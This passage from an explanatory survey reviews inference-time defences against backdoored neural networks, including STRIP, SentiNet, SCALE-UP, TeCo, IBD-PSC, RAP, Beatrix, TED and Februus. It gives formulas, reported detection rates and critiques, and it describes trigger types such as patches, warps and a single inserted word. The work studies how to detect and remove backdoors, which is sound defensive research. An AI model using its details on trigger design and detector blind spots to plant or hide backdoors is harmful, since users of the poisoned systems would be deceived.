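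STRIP rests on an argument, not a theorem: the attacker trained the model to react to the trigger on many different backgrounds, and a blended image is just one more background. Blending also fades the trigger, though a bright patch usually still works at reduced strength. A warp has no pixels of its own, and after blending only part of the picture's content is warped, which may be why STRIP did no better than guessing against warps in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Source-specific triggers, which are designed not to work on some backgrounds, also weaken the signal.

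The formula also differs slightly from the argument behind it. The argument is about whether the answer varies from one blend to the next, but STRIP computes the entropy of each blend's prediction separately and then takes the average. If a model is 98% sure of its answer on every blend of a clean digit but gives a different digit each time, the average entropy is 0.2 bits, the same as if it had given the attacker's class every time. The entropy of the averaged prediction would distinguish the two cases, since it would be close to 3.3 bits in the first. STRIP therefore relies on the model being unsure about blended pictures, and an overconfident model weakens the signal. The low average entropy for clean MNIST images is consistent with this.

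### Pasting the suspicious region elsewhere

STRIP keeps the whole query and adds something to it. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, cut out the part that seems responsible for the answer and move it to other pictures:

1. They compute a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the predicted label $y$, using a method called Grad-CAM. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th map of activations in a late layer and $\alpha_k$ the average gradient of the model's output for $y$ with respect to that map, the heatmap is $\max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.
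2. They keep the area where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. They also make versions of this cut-out without the areas that support other plausible labels. In a face recognition system, this removes the real face and leaves the trigger.
3. They paste the region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them now receive the label $y$.
4. They paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the model's average confidence.
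5. They flag the query if these two numbers lie too far beyond a curve fitted to the values for clean images.

The noise is needed because a large region changes the label of almost any picture just by covering the object in it. Noise of the same size would also lower the model's confidence. A trigger changes the label too, but replacing it with noise leaves the model fairly confident.

On a face recognition model with a backdoor, the trigger changed the answer for 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 365 of those, with one false alarm on 400 clean images. It did much worse on a traffic-sign model that Gu and colleagues had poisoned with a yellow flower as the trigger, catching 85% of the successful attacks and raising false alarms on 13.1% of clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues blame this network's coarse heatmaps, which led SentiNet to cut out parts of the sign along with the flower.

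SentiNet needs gradients, so it is a white-box method, and it runs the model on at least 200 composite pictures per query. Chou and colleagues estimate the delay at about 2.5 seconds, most of which goes into dividing the picture into segments to find other plausible labels. An alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because SentiNet also detects adversarial patches. It caught 98.5% of the successful attacks with one such patch, a sticker computed to make an unpoisoned model answer "toaster". The method also has to find a region to cut out, so it is poorly suited to triggers that are warps or faint overlays.

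### Turning up the brightness

Guo and colleagues based SCALE-UP on an earlier finding that a trigger works just as well, or better, when its pixel values increase. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel in the image and counts how often the label stays the same:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\}, \qquad S = \{3,5,7,9,11\}.$$

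Here $C$ is the classifier, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. The detector flags the query if this share, the scaled prediction consistency, exceeds a threshold. The detector makes five extra queries. When the service runs them together as a batch, an answer takes about 5% longer than without the defence.

Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the detector cuts anything above 1 back to 1. Multiplying by 3 turns every value above 0.33 into 1, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 0.09. The brightest copies are therefore mostly white, with detail left only in areas that were very dark, which helps explain why the network's label for a clean image tends to change.

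Without clean images, the average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.928. Some classes withstand brightening better than others, and the version that uses clean images corrects for this, but the average only rose to 0.933. The weakest result was 0.816, against a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the average without clean images was 0.905 with a ResNet and 0.868 with VGG-19.

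The kind of disturbance turned out to be important. When Guo and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength instead of brightening the image, the average on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.724. The AUROC against patches was still 0.939, but against the invisible sample-specific triggers of Li and colleagues it dropped from 0.945 to 0.421. Noise apparently destroys such delicate triggers before it changes the labels of clean images. (It has other uses, since averaging predictions over noisy copies can give mathematical guarantees against some triggers.)

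### A proof for a simpler model

Guo and colleagues support SCALE-UP with a theorem about kernel regression, which works like a vote among the training images. Each training image $x_i$ votes for its own label with weight

$$K(x, x_i) = e^{-2\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so images similar to the query $x$ count most. According to the theorem, once the training set contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones, the model assigns a triggered image to the target class however much the defender brightens it. The proof compares each poisoned training image with its clean original. The two are identical outside the trigger, so only the pixels inside it can make one of them more similar to the query. If the brightened trigger resembles the original trigger more than it resembles the clean pixels, the poisoned images win the vote.

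That last condition can fail. Suppose a trigger pixel has the value 0.3 and the clean images have 0.6 there. Doubling the brightness raises the trigger pixel to 0.6, which matches the clean images and is 0.3 away from the poisoned ones. The proof avoids this problem by assuming such differences average out over the whole trigger.

The other assumptions are also far from the experiments, where attackers poisoned 5 to 10% of the training data rather than half. The proof also lets pixel values grow without limit, but real pixel values have a maximum, and Hou and colleagues point out two problems this causes. Brightening can turn the area around a white square white, so that the trigger disappears, and a clean image that is already black and white hardly changes and keeps its label. The theorem doesn't cover the second problem because it concerns only triggered images, and a detector works only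 if the labels of clean images change.

Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP can fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suspect that models for these tasks fit clean images so closely that predictions for them become as stable as predictions for triggered images. A simpler explanation for MNIST is that its digits are white strokes on black, so multiplying the pixel values barely changes them.

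### Comparing different kinds of damage

STRIP and SCALE-UP treat a stable answer as suspicious. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, look for an answer that is stable under some kinds of damage and fragile under others. Their detector, TeCo, applies 15 common image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. For corruption $k$ it raises the severity step by step and records the first level at which the label changes:

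$$L_k(x) = \min\{n : C(D_k^n(x)) \neq C(x)\},$$

where $D_k^n$ applies corruption $k$ at severity $n$. If the label survives all five levels, TeCo records 6. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers.

Suppose a clean image loses its label at level 2 for five corruptions, at level 3 for five more and at level 4 for the remaining five. The standard deviation of these levels is 0.82. A triggered image might lose its label at level 1 for seven corruptions and keep it at every level for the other eight, which gives a standard deviation of 2.49.

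TeCo may need as many as 75 extra queries, but defenders can reduce that number by testing fewer severity levels. When Liu and colleagues varied the maximum level from one to five, the average AUROC was at least 0.868 for every dataset and type of network.

To explain this, they hypothesise that a backdoored model learns two tasks at once. For clean images it uses many features of the object, which most kinds of corruption degrade at a similar rate. For triggered images it learns a shortcut that depends on a single pattern, which some corruptions destroy quickly and others leave intact. There is some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues measured how differently three backdoored models reacted to corruption in clean and triggered versions of the same image during training. The difference grew as the models learned the backdoor.

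TeCo misses triggers that survive every corruption at every level. In that case, all 15 recorded numbers are 6 and their standard deviation is 0, the least suspicious score possible. STRIP and SCALE-UP are designed to catch this kind of trigger, so a defender might want to use one of them together with TeCo.

TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four kinds of network. Its worst result was 0.682, against an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer. If clean and triggered scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.943 would catch about 46% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%.

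TeCo can compute its score without clean data, but the defender still needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a threshold of 1 throughout, and the detector classified 79% of inputs correctly on average. Accuracy was only 65% for the convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, even though the average AUROC there was 0.969. The score ranked the inputs well, but 1 was a poor threshold. A defender with a few hundred clean images could have chosen a more accurate one.

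### Amplifying the model instead of the picture

Pixel values have an upper limit but weights don't. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the query alone and amplify the model. Their detector, IBD-PSC, works on batch normalisation layers, which bring the activations $a$ at some point in the network to a standard scale and then stretch and shift them:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

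In this formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. Multiplying both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5.

The defender makes several copies of the model. The first has a few amplified layers at the end of the network, and each further copy has more, working forwards towards the input. A handful of clean images help to decide how many layers to amplify, because the defender can check how much the change harms the model's answers on them. At test time, the original model predicts a label $\hat y$, and the score is the average probability that the $n$ copies give to that label:

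$$\text{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j(x)_{\hat y}.$$

A high score means the copies still agree with the original, so the detector flags the query. The defender can prepare the copies once, but each query then needs one extra run per copy.

In a CIFAR-10 network with 20 such layers, Hou and colleagues amplified more and more of the layers and compared the network's confidence on clean and triggered images. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for both. In models backdoored with a patch, a warp or a physical trigger, it fell for clean images but stayed nearly constant for triggered ones. Hou and colleagues report that the detector is effective against 13 attacks.

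According to the theorem, amplifying a layer enough makes its output vector arbitrarily long, and once the vector exceeds a certain length, the model predicts the target class even for a clean input. Amplification would then change the labels of clean inputs but not those of triggered inputs, which already have the target label.

The theorem can't be true as generally as Hou and colleagues state it, so the case for the method is mainly experimental. The theorem includes the last hidden layer, and many networks pass that layer's output straight to a linear classifier, which gives each class a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If all the features become ten times as large, a class whose weighted sum leads by 3 to 1 then leads by 30 to 10, and the constants matter less. The clean input keeps its label, and the model becomes more confident in it. Amplification can do what the theorem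 describes only in earlier layers, where the enlarged features still pass through further nonlinear steps. In practice, Hou and colleagues found that amplifying a single layer was unreliable and could require an unreasonably large factor, so they amplify several layers by a small factor.

If the theorem held, it would also imply many false alarms on clean inputs from the target class. A real speed limit sign already has the target label, so it would keep that label under amplification just as a triggered stop sign does.

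IBD-PSC requires a model with batch normalisation, as well as access to its weights. Batch normalisation is standard in convolutional networks for images, but most transformers, including nearly all language models, use a different kind of normalisation, so the method would need adapting for them.

### Adding one word to a text

Changing brightness and blending inputs are possible with images but make little sense for text. Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead, reasoning that the trigger would usually survive. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, cites a scathing film review to illustrate how strong a textual trigger can be. A sentiment classifier rated the review negative with 91% confidence, but rated it positive with 95% confidence after the single word "screenplay" was inserted.

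*RAP*, which Yang, Lin and colleagues published in 2021, uses a single added word as a measuring instrument. The defender picks a rare word $w$ and the class $t$ that an attacker would probably aim for, such as "positive". The defender then adjusts the word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, until adding the word to clean texts from class $t$ lowers the probability of that class by a moderate amount. The rest of the model stays as it was. For each query that receives the label $t$, the defender computes the drop

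$$\Delta(x) = p_t(x) - p_t(x + w),$$

where $x + w$ is the text with the word added, and flags the query if the drop is unusually small. Suppose the word typically lowers the probability for real positive reviews from 95% to 75%. If it lowers the probability for the "screenplay" review only to 93%, something other than the content of the review is probably holding the label in place.

RAP relies on backdoor training making the model far more certain about triggered texts than about ordinary ones. A disturbance just strong enough to affect the model's certainty on clean texts therefore has little effect on triggered texts. RAP needs only one extra query, far fewer than STRIP, because the defender calibrates the disturbance in advance. But the defender needs access to the embeddings and some clean texts, and has to guess the target class or prepare a word for each class. The signal should be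 weaker when the trigger is subtle, such as a writing style, because the model may be no more certain about a triggered text than about a clearly positive review. Chatbots need other probes because they answer with text instead of a label.

### How the results hold up in other tests

Guo et al. and Liu et al. both compared STRIP with their own detectors on CIFAR-10, and both studies used three of the same attacks. The table gives the AUROC in each case. The figures from Liu et al. are for a convolutional network.

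| Trigger | STRIP, tested by Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP, same tests | STRIP, tested by Liu and colleagues | TeCo, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| Warp | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |

Both groups found that STRIP fails against warps and invisible triggers. They disagree about patches, where one group found it almost perfect and the other found it mediocre. They used nominally the same attack and dataset, but details such as the network and the exact patch differed, and these evidently matter a great deal. The comparison between SCALE-UP and TeCo in this table is therefore not very informative, since each method's results come from its own designers' experiments.

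Some of STRIP's results are clearly below 0.5, which means that triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones. Liu and colleagues measured 0.283 on CIFAR-10 against the sample-specific attack of Nguyen and Tran. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.717, but a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot know that the score needs reversing. On a larger transformer and larger images, STRIP reached 0.944 against the same attack. A result for one network is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same attack.

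These detectors performed poorly in 2026 tests outside image classification. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC to models that forecast time series such as traffic and weather. Their AUROC ranged from 0.300 to 0.614 across three datasets and two attacks. TeCo did best but was never far above chance (0.5), and IBD-PSC was always below it. A forecast is a series of numbers, so there is no label to check for changes. The attacks also altered only 30% of the variables in each series, which left plenty of clean data to dilute the signal. These failures show how closely the methods depend on having a small set of labels, but they don't refute the original results for image classifiers.

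In the same experiments, the undefended models took 2.5 seconds on average for 200 traffic forecasts. IBD-PSC took 9.9 seconds, TeCo 38 and STRIP 278. Nguyen and colleagues were using STRIP for a task it wasn't designed for, but a hundred extra queries per input take a lot of computation on any large model.

Preparing the input can also remove the evidence of a trigger before any of these tests begin. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) attacked spiking neural networks, which process streams of brightness changes from a special camera. The trigger alters only the timing of these changes, not their number at each pixel. A detector that adds up the changes over time before disturbing them would receive identical inputs with and without the trigger, so no disturbance could tell them apart.

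## Can a trigger be spotted from the network's internal activity?

A backdoored network gives a stop sign with a trigger sticker the same label as a real speed limit sign, but it reaches that label in different ways. Its early layers respond to a red octagon in the stop sign and to a white rectangle with black digits in the speed limit sign. The reaction to the sticker takes over only in later layers. Someone who can read the activations may notice this difference even when the label and its confidence look ordinary.

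*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a triggered input as one that starts close to clean inputs of its original class and ends close to the target class as it passes through the network. A triggered image is certain to differ from clean images of the target class at the input and to share their label at the output, but how long the difference stays visible in the layers between depends on the network and the attack. Every detector in this family assumes that clean and triggered inputs are still separate at the layers it examines, and an attacker who controls training can try to bring them together.

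These detectors need white-box access, so customers of a rented service can't use them. But they tend to add little computation, because the network computes its activations anyway. Most need no extra queries, whereas STRIP usually needs a hundred.

### Distance from the average clean input

Xian and colleagues take the latent representation $\phi(x)$ from a late layer and score the query by

$$s(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu)^\top M_\beta^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu), \qquad M_\beta = (1-\beta)S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I.$$

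Here $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the representations of the clean validation inputs, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\mathrm{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance per dimension. This is the Mahalanobis distance, except that $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, pulls every estimated variance towards the average (shrinkage).

Without shrinkage, the estimate is too noisy to invert safely. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 1,000 inputs in 512 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the variances in $S$ will range from about 0.08 to 2.9. The inverse multiplies squared deviations by about 12 in the directions with the lowest variances, which are low only by chance. Shrinkage with $\beta = 0.5$ narrows the range to 0.54–1.97. Shrinkage is necessary when the dimensions outnumber the inputs, as they do in the 4,096-dimensional layer that Xian and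 colleagues used for another network, VGG-19.

Weighting the directions makes a large difference. On GTSRB, against the invisible sample-specific triggers, plain Euclidean distance gave an AUROC of 0.22, while the shrunk-covariance score gave 0.99. An AUROC of 0.22 means that triggered inputs usually had smaller distances than clean ones. One explanation is that the trigger shifts inputs only slightly, but in directions in which clean inputs hardly vary. If the average variance is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, a shift of length 3 adds 18 to the score in a direction with no variance, but only 0.9 in a direction with a variance of 20.

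The AUROC averaged 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on GTSRB over ten attacks, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for STRIP in the same experiments. The lowest result was 0.71, against a source-specific trigger on GTSRB. Xian and colleagues don't give running times, but computing the score in 512 dimensions takes about 262,000 multiplications, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions in an ordinary prediction.

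Xian and colleagues chose $\beta$ by checking that the clean inputs used to fit the score received similar scores to clean inputs held back from fitting. This gave values of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.7 for text. The check involves no triggered inputs, so it can't find the value that detects them best. They report that the choice hardly affects detection, which is true of the easy cases. On GTSRB, however, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.71 against a clean-label attack and from 0.77 to 0.67 against the source-specific trigger. Heavy shrinkage turns the score back into a plain distance. A defender who sets the threshold on separate clean inputs can probably use less shrinkage, because the scores of the fitting inputs no longer matter.

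The score also doesn't depend on the predicted label, because $\mu$ is the average over all classes. If the network labels an image "speed limit" although its representation looks like that of a typical stop sign, the mismatch doesn't raise the score.

### Activations that occur together

Beatrix, the detector that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) present in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, compares each query with clean images of its predicted class. It measures which activations occur together as well as how strong they are. An inner layer of an image network has many channels, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern appears. If $v$ is the matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

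$$G = vv^\top.$$

The Gram matrix entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. Suppose one channel has the activations (1, 0, 2, 0) at four positions and another has (0, 3, 0, 1). The two are never active in the same place, so the entry is 0. If the second channel's activations were (3, 0, 1, 0) instead, its average would be unchanged but the entry would be 5.

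Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

$$G^p = \left(v^p (v^p)^\top\right)^{1/p},$$

where the powers apply to each number separately. These give more weight to the strongest activations. Ma and colleagues mostly used orders 1 to 4, because adding more took longer without reducing false alarms any further.

A layer with 512 channels yields about 525,000 different numbers in this way, and the defender has only about 30 clean images per class. Estimating how all these numbers vary together is hopeless, so Beatrix treats them one by one:

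1. For each number, it computes the median over the clean images of the class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median.
2. It accepts any value within 10 MADs of the median.
3. If a query's value lies outside this range, Beatrix records by what fraction it overshoots the limit. With a median of 20 and a MAD of 1, the upper limit is 30, so a value of 45 counts as 0.5.
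4. It averages these deviations over all the numbers and flags the query if the average is too high.

Medians also protect against mistakes in the clean set. Beatrix still identified the target class when 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images in each class carried a trigger.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on 4,000 images, half of them with the sample-specific triggers of Nguyen and Tran. On GTSRB, Beatrix detected 99.8% of the triggered images, and 99.8% of its alarms were correct. On CIFAR-10, it detected 99.0%, and 95.4% of its alarms were correct. STRIP detected 23% on GTSRB and 21% on CIFAR-10. Beatrix's results were weaker outside image classification. On a classifier of toxic comments, with a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 89.8% of texts in which the attacker had swapped characters for lookalikes, and 75.2% of texts with a generated sentence added at the end.

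The check took 35 microseconds per image, apparently not counting the ordinary prediction. STRIP took 40 milliseconds, and SCAn, an older detector, took 13.6 seconds. SCAn looks for two separate groups among the inputs that receive the same label. Its designers estimated that it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, so an attacker could get into a building dozens of times first.

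Ma and colleagues argue that simpler statistics are inadequate against sample-specific triggers. In their tests, about 60% of the activations did not follow a normal distribution, and SCAn, which assumes that they do, caught only 28.6% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images. But results from Xian and colleagues count against this explanation. Their distance score and plain Euclidean distance both had an AUROC of at least 0.99 against the same attack on both datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups trained their own models, but it suggests that the failure was specific to SCAn and that Gram matrices are not essential against this attack.

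### Following an input through the layers

Both of these scores are snapshots. Topological evolution dynamics (TED), the detector of Mo and colleagues, follows an input from layer to layer:

1. The defender stores the activations of some clean images from every class, 20 per class for CIFAR-10, at each of the chosen layers.
2. When a query arrives, TED sorts the stored images at each layer by their distance from the query.
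3. It records the rank $K_l$ of the nearest stored image that belongs to the query's predicted class.
4. An outlier detector based on principal component analysis compares the list $[K_1, K_2, \dots, K_N]$ with the lists of clean images.

A real speed limit sign might produce the ranks 4, 2, 1, 1, because other speed limit signs are among its closest neighbours throughout. A stop sign with the sticker might produce 35, 28, 12, 1, because its neighbours in the early layers are mostly stop signs and speed limit signs become its closest neighbours only at the end.

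Ranks can be compared across layers, but raw distances can't, because layers have different numbers of dimensions. Mo and colleagues present this as a move from geometry to topology, though the ranking still starts from ordinary distances and discards only their scale. The more important gain may be that the list of ranks is short. For the ResNet-18 they used on CIFAR-10, it has 17 numbers, compared with 512 activations, so far fewer irrelevant dimensions can obscure an unknown trigger.

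One test of TED used an especially difficult attack, designed for the purpose, with triggers that are both sample-specific and source-specific. At a false positive rate of about 5%, TED caught every image on which the attack worked, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It caught more than 92.5% of them on each dataset at every false positive rate tested between 1% and 5%.

Against the simpler sample-specific attack on CIFAR-10, TED caught 91.6% of the triggered images and Beatrix caught 99.0%. However, 99.3% of TED's alarms were correct, compared with 95.4% of Beatrix's. If half the test images carried triggers, as in the main experiments, those figures imply false positive rates of about 0.6% for TED and 4.8% for Beatrix. Beatrix may have caught more triggered images simply because its threshold was looser, so its higher detection rate doesn't make it the better detector.

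TED also worked on larger images, with an AUROC of 0.997 on 100 ImageNet classes and 0.930 on photographs of 83 public figures. For these tests, Mo and colleagues used 200 clean images per class, or 20,000 for ImageNet, which is more than most people who download a model have. In a more encouraging experiment, they set up the detector with 200 images from ten ImageNet classes and tested it on ten other classes. It caught 93.5% of triggered images with a false positive rate of 3.5%, so the pattern of ranks seems to carry over between classes. On toxic tweets, TED caught 92% to 95% of the triggered texts but flagged about a fifth of the clean ones.

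Mo and colleagues expect TED to be faster than Beatrix and STRIP because it is simple, but they don't report timings. TED compares each query with every stored image at every layer, and early layers are large. In a standard ResNet-18 for small images, the first layer produces about 65,000 activations per image, or 65 million for 1,000 stored images. Using fewer layers reduces the work, and accuracy mostly stayed above 90% in tests with as few as a quarter of them.

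Two detectors from 2025 build on TED. *TED++* is meant for defenders with very few clean images. It models the region each class occupies at a layer as a tube and ranks inputs relative to the tube's boundary, so the result depends less on which clean images the defender has. *TED-LaST* defends against attackers who know about TED and distort the neighbour relations it relies on.

### Extracting the backdoor first

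These detectors all look for deviations in any direction. A defender who knew the trigger's direction could do much better, so another strategy is to work out what the backdoor does and check each query for that effect.

Part of the answer lies in the network's last layer. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* looks for the smallest shift $s_k$ that would make the network assign all the available clean inputs to class $k$:

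$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\phi(x_i)+s_k)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

Here $w_k$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $k$, and the formula leaves out that layer's constant terms. If one class needs an unusually small shift, it is probably the target class. On a backdoored ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the computed shift correlated strongly with the average change that the real trigger caused.

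The paper uses this shift to repair the model. To screen inputs, a defender would need to know both how far each input lies in the direction of the shift and what else is in its representation, such as traces of an octagon. Distance alone would not distinguish triggered inputs from real speed limit signs, which also lie far in the direction that leads to the label "speed limit".

A defender with an estimate of the trigger could add it to clean images from every class and record how the network represents them. The defender could then compare the representation of a query labelled "speed limit" with those of real speed limit signs and of stop and warning signs with the trigger added. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2022) combine an estimated trigger with a check on incoming images. Their detector also infers the original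 class of each image it flags, so a service could answer "stop" instead of rejecting the query. They report that it works for a wide variety of networks, datasets and attacks. It needs the model and a small clean dataset, but not the original training data.

The result then depends on the estimate of the trigger. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) addresses the same setting but excludes visible triggers that look innocent, such as a pair of sunglasses. Sample-specific triggers are a more basic problem because there is no single pattern to recover. Ma and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse identified the target class in only 8 of 43 GTSRB models with such triggers, compared with 97% of models with fixed triggers.

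*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) copies the suspect model and briefly trains the copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which avoids having to reconstruct the trigger pattern. The copy quickly loses its ability to recognise ordinary objects, but the backdoor largely survives because none of the new training images contains the trigger.

At test time, both models receive the query. The original labels an ordinary stop sign "stop", while the copy usually labels it something else. Both label a stop sign with the sticker "speed limit", so agreement between them suggests a trigger. The method needs the weights, some labelled clean images and enough computing power for a short round of training. Each query then requires at least one extra run. The training must remove the normal task from the copy without removing the backdoor, which may be hard when the two are closely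 connected. A source-specific backdoor, for example, has to recognise a stop sign before it can respond to the sticker.

### When an unusual input is not an attack

A detector that perfectly separates clean test images from triggered ones may still mistake harmless but unusual inputs for triggered ones. In most tests, the clean images come from the same dataset as those used to set up the detector, so they include few of the unusual inputs found in real use, such as a foreign sign or a photo taken through a cracked lens.

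Ma and colleagues relate trigger detection to out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. An earlier out-of-distribution detector also used Gram matrices, but it needed orders up to 10, while orders up to 4 were enough to detect triggers. The two kinds of anomaly may therefore leave different traces. However, Beatrix adds all deviations into one number, so an alarm can't be traced to one kind or the other.

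The triggers in the difficult attack by Mo and colleagues work only on one class, so an image from any other class can carry a trigger and still get the correct label. "Triggered" can therefore mean either that an image carries a trigger or that the trigger also changes its label. The table shows how often TED and Beatrix flagged each kind of image.

| Dataset | Detector | Trigger works | Trigger present but inactive | No trigger |
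|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TED | 100% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Beatrix | 82.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TED | 100% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 90.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| GTSRB | TED | 100% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| GTSRB | Beatrix | 100% | 62.6% | 4.1% |

Mo and colleagues count an alarm as a false positive if the image contains a trigger that doesn't activate the backdoor. Beatrix often raises such alarms on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so it scores poorly there, whereas TED reacts to triggers that work. But ordinary users don't send images with artificially generated triggers, so Beatrix's extra alarms would expose somebody who is probing the system. TED's approach is preferable if the trigger is an everyday object like sunglasses, which many innocent people wear.

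On a model without a backdoor, TED still wrongly flags roughly the share of inputs the defender chose as the false positive rate. Mo and colleagues therefore tried a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, four standard deviations above the mean score. With this threshold, TED flagged 0.7% of inputs to a clean model and 92.4% of triggered inputs to a backdoored one. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 1 clean input in 30,000 would be that far above the mean, so a normal distribution fits the tail of these scores as poorly as it fits STRIP's entropies.

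Sometimes only a person can decide whether a trigger is present. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied a small network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. The planted trigger was a particular value in the time-to-live field, a counter that limits how long a data packet can circulate. For any single input, a network of this type behaves like a linear function, so they could calculate how much each of the 121 input features contributed to the answer. They grouped inputs with similar contributions and looked for features that contributed far more in a small group than in the largest one.

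This method requires data that already contains triggered examples (1% was enough in the experiments), so it is better suited to reviewing past traffic than to stopping the first attack. An expert in the field must also make the final judgement, because a bias the model picked up by accident can look just like a planted trigger. For example, operating systems use different starting values for the time-to-live counter. If most of the malicious training traffic came from machines with the same operating system, the network could learn to rely on that value without any tampering.

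## Can the trigger be removed so that the input can still be used?

A self-driving car that detects a trigger on a stop sign still has to decide whether to brake. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) designed *Februus* for systems like this, which must respond quickly and often can't discard an input. They put the acceptable delay for self-driving cars at about 100 milliseconds, which is too short to ask a person.

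A neutralising defence processes every query, so even a small loss of clean accuracy can cause more errors than the defence prevents, even if it stops every attack. If ten of a service's 100,000 daily queries carry the trigger, losing one percentage point of accuracy causes about 1,000 extra wrong answers a day to prevent at most ten attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the added delay as well.

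A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee correct answers. Suppose an attacker's sticker is meant to make a model read stop signs as "speed limit". A defended model sees 100 stop signs with the sticker and labels 60 of them "stop", 38 "yield" and 2 "speed limit". The attack success rate is only 2%, but the model misreads 40 signs. Accuracy on triggered inputs, which is 60% here, would show these errors, but many tests leave it out.

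### Cutting the trigger out of a picture

Februus starts with a Grad-CAM heatmap, as SentiNet does, but then repairs the picture:

1. It covers the area where the heatmap exceeds a threshold with a box of neutral colour.
2. A second network fills in the box.
3. The original model classifies the repaired picture.

The defender sets the threshold in advance by finding the largest area that Februus can remove and refill while lowering accuracy on test images by less than two percentage points. The threshold was between 50% and 80% of the heatmap's maximum, depending on the dataset.

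Removing a region without filling it lowers accuracy by up to 10%, so Doan and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to fill removed regions. They placed grey boxes of random sizes at random positions on unlabelled images. A generator learned to fill the boxes, while two other networks learned to distinguish filled images from real ones, one using the whole image and the other only the filled region. Training penalised the generator for differences from the original pixels and for output that the other two networks classified as artificial.

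The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. Without the defence, the attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Attack success with Februus | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Accuracy on triggered images with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
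| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

The last column shows that the model usually gives the right answer after the repair. On traffic signs, it does better on triggered images than on clean ones. This is probably because Februus always removes the most influential region, which is the sticker in a triggered image but part of the sign in a clean one.

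Removing a larger trigger leaves less of the image to classify. On German traffic signs, accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, the attack success rate was only 1.93%, but accuracy had fallen to 80.61%. A source-specific trigger was harder to remove. Doan and colleagues built one that worked on 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset, and Februus reduced its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Lowering the threshold would have removed more of the trigger, but also more of the face.

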